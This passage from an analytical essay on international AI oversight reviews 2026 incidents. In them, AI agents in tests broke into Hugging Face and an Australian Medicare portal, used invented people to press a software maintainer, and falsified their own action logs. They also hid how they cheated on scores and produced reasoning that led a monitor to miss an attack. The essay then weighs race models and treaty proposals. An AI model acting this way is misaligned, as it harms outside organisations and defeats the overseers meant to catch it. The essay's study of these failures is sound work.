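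The human failures began weeks earlier. In late May a team at OpenAI saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission, but the people who handled the later security alerts did not grasp what this meant. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report that responders traced the activity to the test and that on-call staff said there was no need to stop it. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the internal service. OpenAI rebuilt it, blocked the routes it had found and resumed testing on 7 July, but agents found another way out the next day.

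OpenAI already had a system that scans agents' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but was not running it on these tests. The company estimates that the system's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. The alert that led OpenAI to the attack came on 19 July. By then Hugging Face had disclosed an intrusion by an AI agent without knowing whose it was, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* recounts.

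METR's review had limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI tools, which they describe as often unreliable, to read the transcripts. They did not examine how OpenAI ran its own investigation, so the account of what its staff knew and when relies largely on what the company told them.

### Tests with an open door

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how three models broke into the systems of three organisations. The models were told to capture a hidden piece of data in a simulated network, and that they had no internet access. They did have access, because Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had misunderstood each other about the set-up. Neither company noticed for months.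 The two organisations that Anthropic reached hadn't noticed the break-ins either.

The models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company with the same name as the fictional target, but continued. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. An unreleased research model broke into one company's application and stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

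In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment, meaning how well their behaviour matches what their developers intend. It later withdrew much of that judgement. Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the recorded run, with stronger evidence that the internet was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. The research model's decision to stop may have been luck, since it continued in most of its reruns. Anthropic now identifies two faults, recklessness and "biased reasoning", in which a model reads the evidence in whatever way lets it continue the task. It also found a fourth incident, from January 2026.

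The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave agents internet access during a hacking exercise so that they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of the exercise with seven models. In 10 runs, the agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people or organisations. Most came from one sustained effort, in which an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused, which is the kind of protection Narayanan and Kapoor hope for when they recommend resilience. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but says several cases came close to causing it.

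AISI acknowledges that it never told the agents to leave outsiders alone, that some of its prompts wrongly implied the task had no legitimate solution, and that it had no monitoring designed to watch the runs live. General security monitoring raised the alarm on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff shut everything down within about an hour. The faulty prompts only partly explain the behaviour, because agents also overstepped in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

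### A question about medicine spending

The Australian case caused less damage than the attack on Hugging Face, but in one respect it is more worrying. On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent was looking up public spending on medicines as part of an internal test. When a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system, blocked some of the information, the agent found a way round the blocks, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. It obtained non-public aggregate health statistics and internal file names, but OpenAI found no sign that it had reached patient records. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact relatively minor.

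Nobody had asked the agent in the Medicare case to hack anything. Anthropic considers misbehaviour by its own models unlikely in ordinary use, where users don't tell them to carry out a cyberattack. The Medicare case doesn't refute that claim, because it involved another company's unreleased model, but the agent was doing a very ordinary research task.

OpenAI learnt of the breach in August but did not tell the government until 10 September, twelve weeks after the event, in an e-mail to a publicly listed address. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) quotes the apology that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, made to a parliamentary inquiry in October. He said the company had learnt to inform people even when it had only partial information. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*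 reports that he also agreed Australia might never have discovered the breach without that e-mail.

### Which steps have evidence

Plenty of evidence now supports step 1. OpenAI's agents pursued a passing score in ways no one at the company wanted, and researchers have seen simpler versions of this behavior for about a decade. In one well-known case, an agent in a boat-racing game circled endlessly to collect the same rewards instead of finishing the race.

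The evidence for step 2 is good but covers only part of what the theory predicts. Mythos 5 needed an account to publish its package, an e-mail address to open the account, a phone number to get the e-mail address and money to pay for the phone number. It tried to get the money, failed, and found an e-mail provider that didn't require a phone number. OpenAI's agents collected credentials, created a lasting account with high-level access, and in some cases put their own task aside to gather resources for the group. Yet all of them did this for an assigned task or a test score. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, and no attempt by Claude to copy itself out of the test environment. AISI's agents did not try to break out of their sandbox. Step 2 also predicts resistance to shutdown, but that remains an extrapolation from these cases.

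The record on step 3 is mixed. The agents at OpenAI combined several previously unknown software flaws, so they were clearly capable of getting past serious safeguards. But greater ability doesn't necessarily mean worse conduct. Anthropic built a simulated version of one exercise in which the only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 per cent of runs, compared with roughly 30 per cent for two newer models. That is better, though still a lot, and the newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly, that the setting was simulated.

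The best general evidence for step 4 comes from interviews with 14 experts. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) concludes from them that people check an agent's work less critically as it proves useful, and gradually hand over decisions they never meant to give up. It describes a December 2025 case in which a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business, asked to fix a routine bug, deleted and rebuilt a live system and caused a 13-hour outage. The summer's incidents fit this step only loosely, because OpenAI and AISI had failed to tighten supervision as their agents became more capable, rather than coming to trust them through long use. AISI says its decision to allow internet access was such a failure.

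Agents can also weaken supervision themselves. METR found that OpenAI's agents had researched how to alter the records of their own actions. About 7 per cent of the transcripts METR evaluated contained successful falsifications, all on a small scale. Anthropic found that one of its newer monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated.

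Step 5 is still extrapolation. Bollinger and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that nobody had confirmed a case of loss of control, and the July attack meets only part of the definition. The agents acted against OpenAI's intentions, and the company's first attempt at correction failed within days, but OpenAI could still stop the runs once its staff understood what was happening. The missing element is an agent that keeps acting after competent people notice it and try to stop it.

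### Deterrence, speed, copies and borders

Even without step 5, agents change the problem an overseer would face. Threats of punishment work on people who fear them, but a prison sentence means nothing to an AI agent. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement, then learnt that it came from a test, and its chief executive said he saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part. The only penalty that visibly shaped the agents' behaviour was a failing score, which they tried to avoid by hiding how they had cheated. Developers decide what gets a failing score, so any deterrence has to work on them. That is possible, but the law may not be ready for it. Australia's task force is examining whether anyone committed an offence and whether existing law suits such cases, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

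The agents also worked fast. They found usable Hugging Face credentials on 10 July, were running code on the company's servers on 11 July, and had high-level access to several groups of machines by 12 July. An international body that meets every few months could not intervene that quickly, so it could only set requirements beforehand or draw lessons afterwards. But speed matters most when nobody is monitoring the agents. The Claude runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, long enough for a person who received an alert to stop them. OpenAI now expects its staff to pause an activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

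The number of copies may matter more than their speed. In the earlier example of misuse, it took ten million capable people to produce ten expected attackers. Ten thousand agents, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking out of a test, would produce ten expected breakouts. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July tests. Unlike the people in the earlier example, these agents did not each have to find their own way out, because once one agent's method was on the message board, all of them could use it.

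Copying also helps the defence, because one improvement can reach every copy. OpenAI found that the instructions and controls in its public product can make a model more than a hundred times less likely to attack infrastructure in such tests. In the example, a hundredfold reduction would lower the expected number of breakouts from ten to 0.1, and the chance of at least one to just under 10 per cent.

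The effects reached people who had no say in the tests. OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. One incident affected a German wiki, which Fortune (2026) describes as hijacked. Two days later, Fortune reported that outside researchers, rather than OpenAI, had found more affected sites. A government may also mistake such an incident for an attack. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asks how Washington or Beijing would convince the other that agents in its sensitive infrastructure were not a deliberate attack. Such an accident could therefore start a conflict that neither state wanted, even if the agents did little damage.

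### Engineering failures

The computer scientist Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, holds that these incidents were mainly engineering failures. Much of the evidence above supports him. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. At OpenAI, broken tasks gave the agents a reason to cheat, and the company had a monitor but was not running it. On this view, talk of rogue machines distracts from negligence that ordinary care would fix.

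AISI's figures suggest that the environment wasn't the whole explanation. Mythos 5 overstepped in 9 of 43 runs, or 21 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, did so in 1 of 35, and the other five models never did in their combined 44 runs. If open internet access and bad prompts were all that mattered, the actions should have been spread more evenly across the models. The comparison is rough, because faulty prompts may have affected some models more than others, and some agents reused accounts that earlier ones had left behind. Weaker models may have stayed within limits only because they lacked the ability to overstep. But the refusals on OpenAI's message board also suggest that agents in a similar situation did not all act alike.

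A defender of LeCun's reading can reply that a model's tendencies are also a product of engineering, since developers train them in. That is true, but it makes the claim much weaker, because nearly everyone who worries about loss of control would agree that people build the systems and could in principle build them better. The remaining disagreement is whether developers can find and correct such tendencies before the systems become too capable to contain. Anthropic's pre-release tests did not reveal how serious the problem in Mythos 5 was, which is a reason for doubt, though the lower rates in its newer models give some confidence.

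In the 2026 incidents, protection from machines and protection from ourselves were a single need, because human and machine failures combined to cause the harm. People set a goal carelessly or left access unsecured, an agent did something nobody had asked for, and people noticed late or were slow to tell those affected. Better conduct at any one of these points could have prevented or reduced the harm. The two needs would separate only if an agent escaped from operators who had made no serious mistake, which did not happen in any of the incidents. For now, then, rules that bind the people who build and test agents can do much to protect everyone from the agents. Such rules would become less useful as agents got better at defeating well-run safeguards.

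LeCun's reading therefore doesn't remove the case for oversight across borders. Airliners and reactors have no intentions, but states expect failures and want to learn from them, so they regulate both partly through international agreements. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944 and its annexes, the state where an airliner crashes opens an investigation, and the states where the aircraft was registered and built can take part. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, governments agreed on a convention requiring states to notify others of nuclear accidents that may affect them.

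AI has no equivalent of air accident investigators with legal powers, who do not need an invitation from the manufacturer. METR has called for independent investigations into the root causes of agents' misbehaviour, which, The Decoder reports, would include tracing the behaviour to particular training runs. METR's own review of the July attack depended on an invitation from OpenAI, which could remove non-public information from the published report. METR also admits that, while drafting and editing, it kept in mind that a harsh experience might discourage other companies from inviting investigators.

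An intrusion by an agent can be harder to notice than an aircraft crash, which limits the comparison with aviation. Australia might never have learnt that an agent had entered its Medicare portal. A duty to report that fell only on victims would miss such cases, so it would have to fall on the developers, who hold the records and are often in another country.

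## Why national rules are said to fall short

A government can order developers on its territory to report what their agents do, but most governments have no major developer on their territory. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines the rules of twenty jurisdictions where no company trains frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day), including the European Union. Companies in the United States and China build most of those models. Other governments have to regulate products made abroad by firms they can neither license nor tax.

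That doesn't yet establish premise 4, that separate states cannot contain the dangers. If the United States and China each regulated their own developers as strictly as the rest of the world would want, nobody would need a global overseer. Supporters have to explain why states are unlikely to do this. Their explanations rest on simple models and depend heavily on the assumptions of those models.

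### Risk that falls on other people

An externality is a cost or risk that a decision places on people who had no part in it. Suppose a developer plans to release a system that will bring $40 billion in benefits but might cause a disaster costing $1,000 billion. The developer will keep $10 billion of the benefits, and its owners can lose at most the company's value of $50 billion. (All figures are invented.) The table shows the highest risk of disaster that each party would accept if it weighed only its own expected gains and losses.

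| Who decides | Gain | Loss in a disaster | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | $10 billion | $50 billion | 20% |
| The developer's country, including the developer | $30 billion | $250 billion | 12% |
| The rest of the world | $10 billion | $750 billion | 1.3% |
| The whole world | $40 billion | $1,000 billion | 4% |

A national regulator who cared only about fellow citizens would block some releases that the developer would choose, but would still accept three times the risk that makes sense for the world as a whole. People in other countries would want a limit even stricter than the one that makes sense for the world, because they bear most of the harm and get little of the gain. Europe is in roughly that position. UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact* reports that ministers from EU countries pressed for an international agreement on 1 December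 2026.

The gap arises because the developer and its country get a larger share of the benefits than of the harm. If they got a smaller share of the benefits than of the harm, they would be too cautious, and this does happen. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators in the American economy kept only about 2 per cent of the value of their innovations. A developer that kept 2 per cent of the $40 billion and stood to lose $50 billion would refuse any risk above 1.6 per cent, which is stricter than the world would want.

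The externality argument therefore doesn't hold for every technology. It is strongest for very large disasters, since a company can't lose more than it is worth. If the disaster would cost $10,000 billion, the same developer would still accept a risk of 1.6 per cent, although the world's limit would have fallen to 0.4 per cent.

Extinction is an exception, because owners who expect to die along with everyone else have a selfish reason to be careful, and so do the members of their government. They might still take the risk if they misjudged it or thought a rival would take it anyway.

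### The race to be first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how rivals push one another to take fewer precautions. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ, and each team chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

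A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

Suppose two teams, with µ = 1 and e = 1, don't know either team's capability, including their own. If both choose complete safety, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning without a disaster. If one cuts its safety to about 0.82, it wins two races in three, and its chance of winning without a disaster rises to about 54 per cent. The other team has the same incentive, and they stop undercutting each other only when both reach 0.5. Each team's chance of winning without a disaster is then 25 per cent, and the world faces a 50 per cent risk of disaster.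 Even selfish teams would therefore gain from an enforceable agreement on safety.

With n teams that know nobody's capability, the risk of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en. The model has other formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With µ = 1, they give the following risks of disaster.

| What teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
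|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Extra competitors raise the risk in every row of the table, because a team that would probably lose anyway has less to lose by cutting corners. Extra teams can reduce the risk in one case outside the table, when capability matters much more than corner-cutting (a high µ) and teams know only their own capability. Only weak teams cut corners in that case, and a weak team is then unlikely to win.

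The danger is also greater when teams know their rivals' progress than when they are completely ignorant. If every team's capability is known to all, the leading team takes only as much care as its lead allows. Its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and e = 1, its safety level is 0.3 and the risk of disaster is 70 per cent.

This complicates the case for milder forms of oversight. Companies can report accidents without revealing how close they are to a breakthrough, but common tests and inspections might reveal that. An overseer that published every developer's progress but had no power over their precautions could do harm. Secrecy isn't an easy remedy because, as Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge, it makes it harder to build trust and reach agreements.

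The percentages are not forecasts. The model assumes that there is one race with one prize, that no court or customer punishes recklessness, and that safety always slows a team down. If buyers prefer reliable systems, a careful team might gain ground. The model also assumes that teams cannot make binding agreements, which is much more realistic for twenty teams than for two.

The number of teams also raises a problem for premise 4. The newsletter writer Alberto Romero, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks two American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, now dominate the frontier. Two teams are enough for a dangerous race in the model, but since both companies are under one government, Congress could easily require the same precautions of both. The race supports international rules only to the extent that foreign rivals are close enough to affect it.

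### What developers say about competition

Developers' own statements are some evidence that competition makes them less cautious. In July 2026, they appealed for coordinated restraint in *Pacing the Frontier*. Two months later, Anthropic's chief executive took up the phrase in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), arguing that commercial incentives can drive a "race to the bottom" and that companies must slow the rate at which they make models more capable.

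Dario Amodei gave two reasons for the change of mind. The first was that AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, which he thought had made progress drastically faster since about the summer. The second was the attack on Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over much of the internet, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

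His plan has three parts. Each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access without waiting for anyone else. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who agreed and said that pacing had been a primary topic of discussion at his company in recent weeks.

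Critics suspect the AI industry of acting out of self-interest. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that the race is harmful but points out that Anthropic is winning it and is preparing to sell shares to the public. He doubts that the industry should police itself. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* predicts that only rich, established companies could afford to comply with the rules. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination between companies would be legally difficult and need government support. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, consider the industry's request for an exemption from competition law a ruse.

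The critics may well be right about who gains, but that doesn't show that the rules are unnecessary. If a regulator in the race model forced every team to choose complete safety, the most capable team would still finish first, and its AI would be certain to work, so it would gain the most. The risk of disaster would also fall to zero for everyone else. Whether a real rule favours incumbents depends on its details. A compute threshold can spare small companies by applying rules only when training uses more than a set amount of computation. California set one at 10²⁶ operations in 2025.

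A company's account of its own temptations is weak evidence by itself, because it can also serve to excuse past conduct. But people with no financial stake have made the same diagnosis. Kleine Zeitung's *KI-Wettlauf auf Kosten der Sicherheit?* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, warned in October that competition might be so intense that companies neglect safety and spend too little time testing their models.

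The appeals give less support to international rules than one might expect. The American Conservative quotes Amodei calling regulation of all the American frontier companies the most effective method of pacing. He puts global coordination last.

### Well-meaning actors who disagree

Unlike a race, the unilateralist's curse can do damage without rivals. It arises when people with the same goals judge the evidence differently. If each of five well-meaning actors independently has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly going ahead with something harmful, the chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent. With ten actors, it is about 65 per cent.

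*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) models a group of actors who each estimate a project's true value with some random error. If the project's harm equals one standard deviation of those errors, roughly the size of an ordinary mistake, each actor has about a 16 per cent chance of thinking the project beneficial. With four actors, the odds are about even that at least one goes ahead, although none of them is biased or selfish.

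"The Unilateralist's Curse" gives the example of twenty countries that can each cool the planet by spraying particles into the air. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth thinks the benefits exceed the costs, so it sprays and temperatures fall everywhere. National laws don't prevent this, because if scientists in every country defer to their own government, the most optimistic government decides for everyone. Unlike the race, the curse supports the argument for global oversight even if every government is honest and public-spirited.

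If five governments followed a majority vote, at least three would have to make the same mistake, which would cut the chance of a wrong decision from 41 per cent to 0.9 per cent. But states rarely submit to majority votes on matters of security, and where an international body needs unanimity, the curse is reversed. If each of five members has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly vetoing a good measure, the measure fails 41 per cent of the time. Bostrom and colleagues give the examples of the United Nations Security Council and treaties that take effect only when every signatory has ratified them. Giving an overseer's members vetoes might therefore replace the risk of hasty action by separate states with a risk of delay.

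All these figures assume independent errors, and a vote wouldn't help governments that all relied on the same flawed report. The curse is milder when few actors can reach the frontier. The chance of at least one mistake is 19 per cent with two actors and 27 per cent with three. But the risk grows as actors make more decisions. If three actors each consider ten harmful projects, they have thirty chances to err, and the chance of at least one mistake is 96 per cent.

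History doesn't clearly favour conformity. In 1859 Thomas Austin released a few rabbits in Australia for sport, with terrible results for farmland. Daniel Ellsberg also acted alone when he leaked the Pentagon Papers, but many people are glad he did. Bostrom and colleagues concede that their principle might not have done more good than harm in the past, though they add that people may remember unilateral successes better than failures. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, bases its case against them mainly on that concession. A further reply, for the technologies in premise 1, is that mistakes people survived, such as Austin's, are a poor guide to mistakes they wouldn't survive.

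Real cases often mix honest error with rivalry. Joseph Rotblat, who later signed the Russell-Einstein Manifesto, realised in 1939 that a nuclear chain reaction was possible and vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which set off Britain's bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

### Law that reaches abroad

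A government can regulate a foreign company that wants to sell to its citizens. The EU's AI Act of 2024 uses this power to require providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to assess and reduce that risk. On 14 October 2026 Virkkunen told a summit in Dublin that the EU therefore already had the legal framework to deal with incidents like those of the summer. In remarks published in ECO's *Bruxelas quer controlar riscos da IA sem perder terreno* (2026), she said the duties cover every advanced model on the European market, whether the provider is in Beijing, Shanghai or San Francisco.

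The Commission has started to use these powers. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją. "Istnieje ryzyko* reports that the Commission asked about ten companies with the most advanced models about safety, including OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies. Such requests can lead to investigations and fines.

A law in one large market can change products everywhere without a treaty. The EU's data protection law did this, because companies that had rebuilt their systems to comply had no reason to maintain a weaker version for other countries. Cakirtekin (2026), in *EU technology chief warns of AI losing human control*, reports that Virkkunen expects something similar for AI and told a Finnish broadcaster in August that international companies take EU rules into account.

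Schwab and colleagues describe a dispute about whether she is right. One side argues that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and just write extra documents for its European customers, so people elsewhere gain nothing. The other side argues that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, and that making a separate model for each market would cost more than following the code everywhere. The second argument seems stronger for measures that change how a developer trains a model, while the first seems stronger for reports and disclosures.

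Even a law that changed every product on sale might miss some of the danger. Rules that depend on access to a market give regulators little control over a model that nobody is selling yet, such as the one behind most of the attack on Hugging Face. A developer could also leave the European market, and Europe has few other means of pressure. According to UA.News' *Dublin declaration on developing sovereign AI in the EU presented*, Europe has about 5 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, compared with about 75 per cent in the United States.

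Other countries' laws do little to fill the gap. Schwab and colleagues found that only 22 per cent of the relevant provisions in the twenty jurisdictions they studied were legally binding. Outside the EU, none of the jurisdictions legally required model developers to evaluate their models.

Virkkunen wants international rules in addition to the AI Act. caleaeuropeana.ro's *UE pledează pentru adoptarea unor norme globale privind inteligența artificială* reports that in September she called global norms "really needed" because the EU's duty to guard against loss of control doesn't apply worldwide. But she rejects an agreement to slow AI down. According to ABC Color's *Vicepresidenta de la CE no ve realista un acuerdo global* (2026), she believes someone will always be willing to speed up. She prefers common safety standards, a much weaker form of oversight.

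### Deterrence between powers

States might also restrain one another with threats. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang describe a stand-off they call "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which each state holds back from trying to dominate the others through AI because it expects its rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals might begin with cyberattacks on the computers that train the model, and in the extreme they could bomb the data centres.

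Deterrence is attractive because it needs no trust and no new institution. It relies on the same rivalry that makes it hard for states to build an overseer. A government that stops a reckless foreign project is protecting itself, so nobody has to persuade it to act for the common good.

Critics, among them Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation, have questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack that nobody could miss, whereas under the AI version a government would have to strike first, based on guesses about a rival's progress in research. Those guesses would be difficult to check, because software is easier to hide than missile silos. If there were a 1 per cent chance each month that one side mistook ordinary research for a bid for dominance, the chance of at least one such mistake within ten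 years would be 70 per cent.

A threat of sabotage also gives a government reasons to hide its work or finish it sooner. It resembles the fear of a first strike that Bostrom thought could start a war between sane opponents. Rivals would be less likely to misjudge each other if they could see each other's work. Hendrycks and his co-authors favour more transparency about data centres, so a stable version of deterrence would need some of the same verification that a treaty would.

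Deterrence also does not address most of the dangers in premises 2 and 3, because it works by influencing governments' deliberate choices. Nobody at OpenAI chose to attack Hugging Face, and a foreign threat would not have made the company notice its agents' message board sooner.

### A responsible leader

Many people who accept that AI is dangerous think it is safest for a careful developer, or a democratic country, to stay ahead. The race model partly supports this view, since a team with a longer lead can take more precautions. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) adds an effect missing from the model, arguing that a successful company can start a "race to the top" in which rivals copy its precautions. He tells new recruits to inform the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested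 in that practice. He also argues that it is neither feasible nor desirable to stop developing AI, partly because authoritarian states might build it first.

The recruitment story is plausible, though it comes from the person with the most reason to believe it. Amodei admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that this harm outweighs the strategy's benefits. He says Anthropic's example leads others to race towards more powerful AI as well as towards better safety, and he thinks even Anthropic's standards are badly inadequate. He also points to Amodei's remark that a company can raise standards from second place.

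In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks which capabilities it has to lead in, by how much and for how long. He also asks how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage, and why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to provide one.

Deciding who the responsible leader is can also be difficult. Every team can believe that it is the careful one and so must hurry. If several do, the team with the highest opinion of its own caution may take the greatest risks, much as the most optimistic actor determines the outcome under the unilateralist's curse.

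Unless its rival also slows down, a leading country can delay its own progress by no more than its original lead before the rival catches up. Suppose American developers are six months ahead of Chinese ones, and both normally advance at the same pace. If the Americans slow to three-quarters of that pace, they lose three months of their lead each year and are level after two years. By then they have reached a point they could have reached six months earlier at full speed. A sharper slowdown would use up the lead sooner, but the delay would still be only six months.

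Amodei hopes for an extra year or two to make AI safer before models reach critical levels of capability. In *AI slow down*, Kumari (2026) notes that Amodei himself acknowledges that the American lead limits how much democracies can slow down. Amodei therefore supports restricting sales of advanced chips to China, which might lengthen the lead. If the safety work takes longer than the lead lasts, the United States will have to persuade China to slow down too, and each will want a way to check that the other has.

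## What a global overseer would do, step by step

Proving that a rival has really slowed down is among the hardest jobs a global overseer could be given. Supporters also have easier jobs in mind, and three recent proposals cover most of the range.

In an open letter published on 13 October 2026, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international oversight body, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). The body would set containment standards for AI models that are good at hacking and keep a registry of serious security incidents.

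Guterres made a broader appeal on 23 November, at the end of an AI safety summit in Bridgetown, Barbados. He urged states to develop a common framework within a year and to set up independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The summit ended without an agreement. According to Berliner Zeitung, Guterres wants compatible national approaches rather than a single global model. He leaves office at the end of December, so someone else will have to pursue the framework.

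The strictest plan is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. Under the draft agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition that halts, potentially for decades, progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.

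Between them, these proposals involve seven functions.

| Function | What goes in | Who decides | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Developers' accounts of accidents and near misses | Registry staff, who choose what counts and who hears of it | Warnings and lessons |
| Common tests | Access to models | Evaluators who have agreed on methods | Results that people can compare |
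| Containment standards | Descriptions of test environments | A standards body, usually with national regulators | Rules for isolating risky models |
| Inspection and chip tracking | Sales records, site visits, data on chip use | Inspectors and the states that send them | Evidence of who keeps the rules |
| Licensing | A developer's plan for a training run | A licensing authority | Permission, conditions or refusal |
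| Prohibition | Evidence that some work is too dangerous | Member states | A ban and a definition of what it covers |
| Response to a breach | An alarm and the evidence behind it | Member states | Shutdowns, sanctions or, in the extreme, sabotage |

### Incident reporting

A registry helps mainly with accidents and early signs of loss of control. The best evidence for a registry comes from July, when OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to discover its own three break-ins. Anthropic heard about OpenAI's problem because the attack was already public. A registry could also spread news of incidents that never make the news, which is why Guterres asked at Bridgetown for more openness about near misses.

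World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report led by researchers in Beijing and Cambridge, defines an AI incident as an event that causes consequences such as injury, property loss or disruption to critical infrastructure. The unauthorised internet access that OpenAI staff saw in late May would fall outside this definition unless it caused harm of that kind, yet it was the warning that OpenAI most needed to act on. A registry therefore needs a separate rule for near misses. Fewer than 30 per cent of the 24 countries assessed in the report had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

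A registry can't record incidents that nobody notices, and developers may not report the ones they do notice. If they detect half of their incidents and report half of those, the registry will be missing three-quarters. The totals can also mislead, because a country that doubled its rate of detection would appear to have become twice as dangerous, and neighbouring countries with poor monitoring might mistake their own low totals for a sign of safety.

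The scientists who signed the letter want the registry to become public eventually. A delay gives developers time to repair a fault before malicious readers learn about it, but the people at risk also find out later. One compromise would be to warn the victims at once and publish the technical details later. Under that rule, Australia would have heard about its Medicare portal in August instead of September.

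The United States and China have agreed on something narrower, a channel for incidents and a dialogue on risks and benefits. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports how each government described the September agreement. The two texts are almost identical, except that the White House writes "SI", for "super intelligence", where Beijing writes "AI". Neither defines an incident. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times, asks whether the word covers a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who will staff the channel on each side.

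Even a well-designed channel would not answer LaRoche's question of how either government could convince the other that an intrusion was an accident. Washington would call it an accident even if it had ordered the attack. Its claim would be much more credible if it came with evidence that Beijing could check, such as logs of the test from which the agents had escaped. American officials would have to be willing to hand over a company's logs, and those logs would have to be reliable, but OpenAI's agents falsified some of theirs.

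### Common tests and outside evaluators

To assess the risk of misuse, tests can measure how much a model would help an attacker. To assess the risk of loss of control, they can measure how often the model breaks rules when that would help it finish a task. Developers already run such tests on their own products. An overseer would add a common testing method and an examiner who doesn't work for the company.

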